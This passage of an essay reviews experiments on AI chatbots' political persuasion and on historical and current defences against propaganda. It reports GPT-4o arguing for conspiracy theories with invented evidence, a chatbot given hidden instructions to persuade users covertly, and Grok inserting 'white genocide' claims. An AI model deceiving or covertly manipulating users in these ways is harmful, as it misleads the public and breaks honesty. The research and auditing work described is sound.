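Lin and colleagues took their figures for advertising from earlier studies. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested a real advertisement and chatbots in the same experiment. The issue was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while chatbot conversations raised it by an average of 20.3 points across four chatbots.

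Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 19,145 people in all, but this is their only direct comparison with an advertisement. A technical fault replaced their other advertisement, on the minimum wage, with a blank page, so they used a figure from an earlier study instead. They later tested the newest models without an advertisement for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive of these and Grok 4 the least.

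The chatbots also took up more of people's time. In a typical conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words, which take two or three minutes to read, and participants had to type their own replies. The advertisement may have been more persuasive per minute of attention. This matters more to a propagandist, who has to buy or earn people's attention, than to a researcher who is already paying the participants.

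The advertisement's success is a reason for caution about these experiments. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, but in this survey a single video moved opinion by 13.5 points. Opinions on a narrow issue like college fees are easier to change than a vote for president, but some of the difference probably comes from paying people to watch and then questioning them immediately, which would inflate the results for chatbots too.

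Chen and colleagues also found that telling chatbots to use facts doesn't always make them more persuasive. It did for Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 points to 11. GPT-5 did best with a plain instruction to persuade, which often led it to suggest actions such as signing a petition.

### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

If people respond to evidence, true claims should have an advantage, because there is more good evidence for them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans in four experiments. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model that was allowed to lie then argued for or against it. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

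| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Ordinary, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Ordinary GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as readily as the version without safeguards, and its arguments for them were, on average, about as persuasive as its arguments against them. The arguments against them had an advantage only when the researchers required the model to be truthful. One participant's confidence that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 percent after a conversation full of invented evidence.

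This is compatible with Mercier's view that good arguments can overcome people's resistance to a message. These participants had no firm belief to defend, and the chatbot gave them seemingly good arguments that they couldn't easily check during the conversation. They rated its arguments as stronger, and its information as newer to them, than participants did when the chatbot argued against a theory.

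Truth had some advantages. The version without safeguards moved 16 percent of participants by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, but only 7 percent when it argued for one. A second conversation that corrected the false claims also lowered belief to below its starting level. The participant who had been 99 percent sure about the aircraft ended at 10 percent. But the researchers corrected participants immediately, and people misled by propaganda may never hear a correction.

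A safeguard also helps only if the person running the model uses it. The instruction to be accurate cut the harmful effect by about two-thirds, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories, but someone running an open model can leave the instruction out.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

People are a harder test for chatbots than advertisements, which can't answer back. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. Each persuader held text conversations with strangers about British policies, and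 the researchers compared the results with those from a chat about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 of the best tournament performers | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |
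| AI without these limits | about 13 to 14 |

No individual clearly beat the AI. For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their results improved slightly, but the change could be due to chance.

Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the AI had to write at about the debaters' speed and length, it made around 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Its earlier advantage apparently came from giving people more material rather than from arguing more cleverly.

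This advantage may therefore depend on the conversation being typed. At an ordinary speaking pace, a debater could say about 240 words in 95 seconds, and a chatbot that speaks aloud can't go much faster without becoming hard to follow. Canvassers usually talk to people face to face, so the experiment also took away much of what they are good at. The experiment is a fair test of text messages and online chats, where campaigns increasingly reach voters, but it doesn't show that a chatbot would beat a good canvasser at the door.

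Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested whether AI could change what people do. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by about 7 pence. The donations were real money, but giving away an extra 21 pence of an unexpected bonus is much easier than changing one's vote.

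The effects on opinion had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI talked with each person for a few minutes, while Coughlin's regular listeners had heard him for years. The results don't show whether regular conversations would sustain the effect.

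### When people think a chatbot is biased

Participants in most of these studies had little reason to think the chatbot favored the other political side. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, gave some participants a reason to think so. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and had ChatGPT try to change their minds.

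Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. A stronger version, which added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, reduced persuasion by 28 percent. Without a warning, about 34 percent of people fully abandoned their original view, compared with 22 percent of those who saw the stronger version. People who saw the stronger version also wrote more and argued back more.

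ChatGPT still had almost three-quarters of its usual effect on people who had just read that it was biased against them. The warning also had a drawback, because it weakened the effect of views that most economists hold. As with warnings about deepfakes, an accusation of bias can make people resist accurate information as well as propaganda. It can protect them from a hidden campaign only if someone has discovered the campaign.

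### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In ordinary life, people rarely sit down for a nine-minute argument with a chatbot about a policy. They ask about recipes, emails and work. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what a chatbot can do under those conditions. They built their own, with web search, voice and image features, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups for another eight weeks:

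- In the covert group, hidden instructions told the chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It was to do so in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally.
- The control group used the chatbot without these instructions.
- The overt group also used the ordinary chatbot, but in the final survey its members had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

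Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits easily into conversations about jobs and money. This should make it one of the easiest topics on which to persuade people covertly.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion towards the chatbot's side by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were roughly 1 percentage point for covert persuasion and 21 for the overt conversation. The covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero, and the weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect.

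One reason is that many users in the covert group never encountered the subject of basic income. After five weeks, only about a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page for users in all three groups. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had encountered the subject.

The figure of 0.034 is an average over the whole covert group, including the 40 percent who never encountered the subject. Dividing by the share who did gives an estimate of the effect on them:

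0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057

This assumes that the whole effect came from the 60 percent of people whose conversations mentioned basic income. That is plausible, though the hidden instructions could have subtly changed other answers about work or money. It also assumes that nobody in the other two groups met the same arguments. Velez and colleagues' own adjustment allows for those who did, and counts only conversations in which the chatbot argued the side it was meant to. That lowers the divisor to 51 percentage points and gives 0.068. Both figures are less than a fifth of 0.36, so the subject's absence from some conversations explains only a small part of the gap.

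The covert arguments were also much shorter, with about 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the overt version. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers used similar instructions to make the chatbot more positive about social media, but paid people to discuss social media. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. Subtle persuasion apparently works better when people are already talking about the subject.

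Timing explains part of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, but many covert arguments were weeks old by then. In the 2025 British experiments, about 40 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect of the overt conversation about basic income faded at that rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14. Velez and colleagues planned a later survey that could have checked this, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. A single overt conversation probably has a larger lasting effect than eight weeks of covert arguments, but not ten times as large.

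The hints did not seem to have a cumulative effect either. The third of users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest (an average of 1.9 versus 0.8), but they were no more persuaded. Both averages are low, so this comparison is little guide to how a hint every day for a year would affect someone.

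Some users seem to have noticed, since the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could lose customers this way. But the covert group sent about as many messages as the others. This may be because everyone needed ten conversations a week to get paid, so the experiment can't show how many would have left without that requirement.

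The study covers one issue, and its users knew they might see persuasive material. Opinions on abortion or a presidential candidate would probably be harder to move. But a company could train a model to persuade instead of only giving it instructions, and could continue the persuasion for years.

The study also didn't include companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for months may treat its political opinions very differently from those of an assistant they have used for four weeks. Users who trusted the experimental chatbot beforehand shifted their views somewhat more than those who didn't (0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

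### What a chatbot's owner could do

In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, such as baseball and sinus treatments. This was too crude to be good propaganda, because users could see that something was wrong. The *New York Times* published an article about it the same month.

An owner who wanted to influence opinion would therefore have to choose between Grok's method, which reached people who hadn't asked about politics but was obvious, and the method Velez and colleagues tested, which was much harder to notice but had little effect. Changing the home page and the news digest nearly doubled the number of people exposed in their study, so an owner does have some ways to reach more people with the second method.

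Chatbots have the best opportunity to persuade when people raise politics themselves. In an AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 21 percent of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November midterms. Such conversations are still a small share of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have one about elections or voting roughly every 20 weeks.

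If all of the 21 percent used the same chatbot, and its owner covertly moved 1 percent of them from one side to the other, as in the estimate for basic income, about 0.2 percent of adults would switch sides. If they all voted, the gap between the sides would change by about 0.4 points, which could decide a very close election. But the estimate of 1 point has a wide margin of error that includes zero, voters are harder to move on candidates, and they use several competing chatbots.

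The estimate might also be too low, because people who ask a chatbot about a candidate expect a full answer. The chatbot could write several hundred words of selected facts instead of slipping in a sentence, which would be closer to the overt conversations. The people who ask may already be strongly committed, because of the same selective exposure that limited earlier propaganda, but some will be undecided voters looking for help.

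An owner can also refuse to help one side. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that if rival campaigns all rely on the same few models, the companies behind those models could give one side an advantage by choosing which positions the models will argue for.

A chatbot can also leave things out. Montesinos paid Peru's television channels largely to keep damaging news off the air, and a chatbot's owner could similarly have it omit a scandal when people ask about a politician. Users would be much less likely to notice a missing fact than an added argument. The basic income experiment tested only added arguments, so its small effect is not much reassurance about omissions.

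## What has limited propaganda in new media, and what is tried against AI-generated propaganda

A defence against propaganda can come too late, and it can also do harm. American radio stations pushed Father Coughlin off the air about ten years after he turned to politics, and the rule they used also kept trade unions from buying airtime. Other defences try to expose propagandists, teach the public their methods, or divide control of a medium so that nobody can seize it. Versions of all these defences are now in use or under discussion for AI.

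### Keeping propagandists off the air

In July 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters adopted a code for its 425 members. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *New Radio Code Outlaws Racial, Religious Attacks*, the code banned racial and religious attacks and stopped stations from selling time for talks on controversial issues, except to political campaigns. Stations instead had to cover those issues impartially and without charge. The association's *NAB Code 1939* (1939) also allowed sponsors to pay for regular debate programmes if the station itself kept them fair.

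Coughlin bought all his airtime, so the code affected him severely even though it didn't name him. But it didn't cancel existing contracts, and Variety (1939) reported that most of his ran into 1940. His chain shrank from a peak of 60 stations to 45 within a year, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *15 Radio Stations Drop Coughlin Talks*, though he added several small stations outside the association. By July 1940 no station in New York would carry him, and he did not return to the air that autumn.

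The code helped end his broadcasts, but it may not have reduced his influence. He kept publishing his magazine until 1942, when the government barred it from the mail and his archbishop ordered him to stop. Counties where radio reception of his broadcasts had been good in 1936 turned even further from Roosevelt in 1944. Similarly, the governor of Kansas had banned *The Birth of a Nation*, but the ban didn't keep the Klan out of the state.

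John Patt, vice-president of WJR, the Detroit station where Coughlin's broadcasts originated, objected that the code violated freedom of speech. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Civil Liberties Union Defends Radio Code* reports that WJR had itself just refused airtime to a minister who wanted to answer Coughlin. Stations also used the code to turn away trade unions, while companies went on sponsoring commentators who shared their views. In 1945, after a complaint from the car workers' union, the federal regulator said that a blanket ban on selling time for controversial issues was against the public interest.

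During the Rwandan genocide, outsiders debated whether to jam RTLM. On 5 May 1994, four weeks after the killing began, Frank Wisner, a senior Pentagon official, advised the White House against it. He wrote that jamming would be ineffective and expensive, that mountains would weaken it and that international law complicated it. The only suitable aircraft cost about $8,500 an hour to fly.

Jamming RTLM around the clock for 100 days would have cost about $20 million at that rate. That is about $400 per perpetrator if the station really accounted for 51,000 of them and jamming had silenced it completely from the first day. Both assumptions are generous, but the figure still suggests that cost was a poor reason to refuse. Timing was a better reason, because most of the killing had already happened by 5 May.

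An international tribunal convicted two of RTLM's founders, Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, in December 2003. In 2007 the appeals judges shortened their sentences and ruled that prosecutors had not proved that broadcasts before 6 April 1994 directly incited genocide. Under this standard, a court could not have closed the station on that charge before the killing began. The trial may have deterred others, but that effect cannot be measured.

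AI companies and social media platforms can close an account at any time, but the Iranian operation that invented seven journalists published articles for 15 months before OpenAI exposed it. People who lose an account can open another or run a model on their own computers, as the operators of the fake French news sites apparently did.

### Making propagandists say who they are

The US Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act in 1938, after a committee investigated Nazi propaganda in the country. People who did publicity work for foreign governments or parties had to register and report who paid them, and from 1942 they also had to label their material. The aim was to show the public who was behind the propaganda without banning it.

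George Sylvester Viereck, a German-American writer paid by Germany, showed how easy the law was to evade. He registered as the correspondent of a Munich newspaper, but did not report that he also ran a publishing house and helped members of Congress with isolationist speeches, which they mailed out at public expense. A jury convicted him in 1942. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction a year later because the original law had not required him to report what he did on his own behalf, and prosecutors had to convict him again.

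The label could also stigmatise honest work. In the 1980s the Justice Department classed three Canadian films as "political propaganda", among them an Oscar-winning documentary about nuclear war. A Californian politician wanted to show the films but feared the label would harm his reputation, so he sued. The Supreme Court upheld the label in 1987, and Congress removed the phrase from the law in 1995.

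Between 1966 and 2015 the Justice Department brought only seven criminal cases under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, possibly because most foreign agents complied. But Russia's Internet Research Agency, which relied on hiding its sponsor, never registered.

The European Union's AI Act applies the same idea to machines. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that a July amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 but left its transparency duties in place. These have applied since 2 August 2026:

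- Companies that provide chatbots must make sure users know they are dealing with AI.
- Companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable marks in what it produces.
- Anyone who uses AI professionally to make deepfakes must label them.
- Publishers must label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). By 18 November, 266 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had signed a voluntary code on how to meet the marking and labelling duties, according to the European Commission (2026).

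Companies mark content in two main ways, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) describes Google's work on both. SynthID hides a watermark in the content itself. C2PA is an industry standard for attaching a signed record of a file's origin and edits. A screenshot loses the attached record, and propagandists who run their own models can leave out both marks. If most AI pictures carry marks, viewers may take an unmarked fake for a real photograph.

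Signed records could be more useful for confirming true reports than for exposing false ones. A photographer at the graves in Minab could have used one to show that the picture came from a camera. But people with older phones would have no such proof, and their pictures might look more suspicious than they do now.

Telling people that a message comes from AI does little to weaken it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments for policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The arguments moved support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100, with no significant difference whether the researchers named an AI model as the author, named a human expert or gave no author. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, found that labels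 often did make AI messages less persuasive. At least one of those studies asked people to judge how persuasive an argument was, and people can give an argument a lower rating and still change their minds because of it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the EU's label a few days before the law took effect. They had 1,500 British adults chat with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. It moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with one. At least 98 percent of people in every group knew they were talking to AI, so the label added almost no information. A third group saw the same label with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim, and their opinions moved by only 6.3 points.

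People therefore seem to need to know what a chatbot is meant to do, which is closer to what the 1938 Act requires than to what the AI Act requires. But propagandists are unlikely to describe their aims honestly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

A warning about a specific fake works better, though not completely. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake of an invented official admitting to a bribe. They asked whether the official was guilty, on a scale from −3 to 3. In one experiment the average answer was 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 after a warning that the video was fake. It was −0.29 among people who saw a version in which noise drowned out the confession. More than a third of the video's effect therefore survived the warning:

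(0.62 + 0.29) / (2.14 + 0.29) ≈ 0.37

The groups had only 34 to 48 people each, and because the official was fictional, some may have treated the video as part of the story. A general warning that deepfakes exist also did some harm, lowering the average from 2.18 to 1.49 among people who watched a real video of the same confession.

### Teaching people to recognise propaganda

Education can reach people before a particular lie does, because propagandists reuse the same methods. Clyde Miller, an education professor at Columbia University, founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis in 1937 with the support of the businessman Edward Filene. Its bulletin taught readers to spot seven devices:

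- **Name calling** attaches a bad label to something so that people reject it without looking at the evidence.
- **Glittering generalities** attach words such as "freedom" to a programme.
- **Transfer** borrows the prestige of something people respect, such as the flag or science.
- **Testimonial** uses the support of a well-known person.
- **Plain folks** presents a leader as an ordinary person.
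- **Card stacking** selects only the facts that help.
- **Bandwagon** claims that everyone else has already joined.

In 1939 the Institute published a book that found all seven devices in Coughlin's speeches. But honest speakers use most of these devices too. A doctor who recommends a vaccine, for example, is giving a testimonial. Critics complained that students were learning to distrust everything. Hadley Cantril, the psychologist who later studied the Martian broadcast, was the Institute's president in 1938 and worried that it was wearing the devices "to a frazzle". He wanted it to investigate who was behind particular campaigns, which it gradually did more often.

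In *Glittering Generalities*, Bauer (2024) uses the founders' letters to argue that the Institute presented a political agenda as science. Filene, a strong supporter of Roosevelt's New Deal, wrote that he would probably give the Institute less money if it became a "scientific" movement instead of real propaganda against business pressure groups. The historian Charles Beard, a board member, compared one draft to a Communist tract and wanted reports "as colorless as a telephone book". Miller hoped that general lessons would make conservative readers more willing to accept later analyses of specific campaigns.

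In Bauer's view, the Institute assumed that clear thinkers would reach progressive conclusions, so it treated disagreement as a sign of manipulation. That is a serious fault in an organization that teaches critical thinking, but it doesn't make the Institute's analysis of Coughlin wrong. The Institute also published a study of Communist propaganda in 1939, despite a board member's strong objections.

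The Institute closed in January 1942, a month after the United States entered the war and just as the government began its largest propaganda campaign since Creel's. It announced that opponents of the war effort could misuse neutral analysis, but Miller wrote privately that it had run out of money because readers weren't renewing their subscriptions. We can't tell from its subscription figures whether readers had become harder to fool.

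Researchers now test a similar method, called prebunking or inoculation. People see a warning about a manipulative technique and a harmless example of it before they encounter the real thing. Before the 2024 European elections, a campaign by Google and the non-profit Moonshot showed such videos to more than 120 million YouTube users. Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, then tested the videos on 19,735 people aged 45 and over. Viewers were better at telling manipulative posts from others than people who had watched highlights of the footballer Lionel Messi's career. The gains ranged from about 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations. Some of the researchers worked for Google or Moonshot, and participants judged the posts soon after watching a video about the technique.

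*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) found much less benefit when people had to apply the lesson unprompted. Nearly 4,000 people watched either a video about emotional manipulation or an unrelated one, and scrolled through an imitation social media feed. When the feed contained real tweets, the manipulation video made almost no difference to how people treated emotional posts. It reduced sharing only when researchers had written every post to be either emotionally manipulative or neutral. The videos probably do even less outside a study, because people pay less attention there.

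In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) addressed the old complaint about general distrust. They replaced the Institute's seven devices with 13 groups of persuasion strategies, taken from 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined, and added a reminder that a persuasive technique doesn't make a claim false.

In an experiment with 749 Americans, this training did not clearly improve people's ability to tell true claims from AI-written false ones. It did help with unfamiliar claims, where the gap between ratings of true and false claims grew by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale. Belief in true claims stayed the same. The reminder may matter, because when Guo and colleagues taught the strategies to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash without it, the model lowered its ratings of true claims but not of false ones. People who got the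 lesson without the reminder did not lower their ratings of true claims.

Short warnings work better against chatbots. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that AI-literacy warnings cut chatbots' persuasive effect by 48 percent in two experiments with 3,208 people. But a warning about AI persuasion in general probably weakens accurate arguments as well as misleading ones, as the warning about ChatGPT's political bias did.

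### Who gets the power next

The strongest free-speech objection is that a government that can close stations, or decide what counts as disinformation, will pass that power to its successor. Germany's last pre-Hitler governments centralised radio and kept the Nazis off it, but the Nazis took over the centralised system once they were in power. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security set up a Disinformation Governance Board in 2022 and soon closed it after fierce Republican opposition. Bauer recounts that the campaign against the board included conspiracy theories and harassment, but people didn't have to believe the conspiracy theories to worry about what a later administration might do with such a board.

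Defenders of regulation can answer that somebody always decides who gets heard. WJR's managers sold time to Coughlin and refused it to his critic. German radio also seems to have reduced the Nazi vote while the Nazis' opponents controlled it, and Hitler would probably have seized the stations even if they had been separate, though perhaps less quickly. Defenders can also favor weaker powers, such as labelling laws. A government that inherits a labelling law can use it to harass critics, but can't silence them as easily as one that inherits the transmitters.

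West Germany organised its broadcasting to guard against propaganda. After 1945 the Americans set up separate regional stations in their occupation zone, while the British set up a single station modelled on the BBC. The stations became public bodies that belonged to neither the government nor private owners. Listeners paid for them through a licence fee, and councils with members from parties, churches, unions and other groups supervised them.

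In 1960, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer founded a national television company under federal control. Several states sued, and in February 1961 the Constitutional Court ruled against the company before it had broadcast anything. The judges said that neither the state nor any single group in society could control broadcasting.

Political parties gained influence in other ways. In 2009 conservatives on a board of the national channel ZDF blocked a new contract for its editor-in-chief, and in 2014 the Constitutional Court limited politicians and officials to a third of the seats on ZDF's supervisory bodies. The system has stopped one chancellor from taking control of a channel, but nobody as ruthless as the Nazis has tested it. Foreign armies imposed it, and only after they had defeated the Nazis.

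A similar structure for chatbots would include several independent assistants, and outsiders would regularly ask them all the same political questions and publish the answers. Companies could also publish their assistants' standing instructions, as xAI began to do after the "white genocide" episode in May 2025. Two months later, Grok praised Hitler, and outsiders could see in the published instructions that xAI had recently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. But xAI blamed a different software change, so the instructions may not have revealed the cause.

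The basic income experiment is somewhat encouraging for auditors. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that regulators could deal with open persuasion more easily. Hidden persuasion would be harder to catch. An auditor who asked the researchers' chatbot about basic income once from a new account could have missed its slant. Because it argued against each user's view, averaging its answers to many users might have made it look balanced. Auditors would need to hold long conversations from test accounts that express different opinions, or get access to the hidden instructions.

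Auditors would also have to decide what counts as slanted, which again raises the question of who holds that power. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and named "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology to keep out. A later president could keep the rule but reverse the definition. If several independent groups ran the audits and published their questions, no government could reverse the definition alone. There is little evidence yet, though, on whether companies would change their chatbots in response to the audits.
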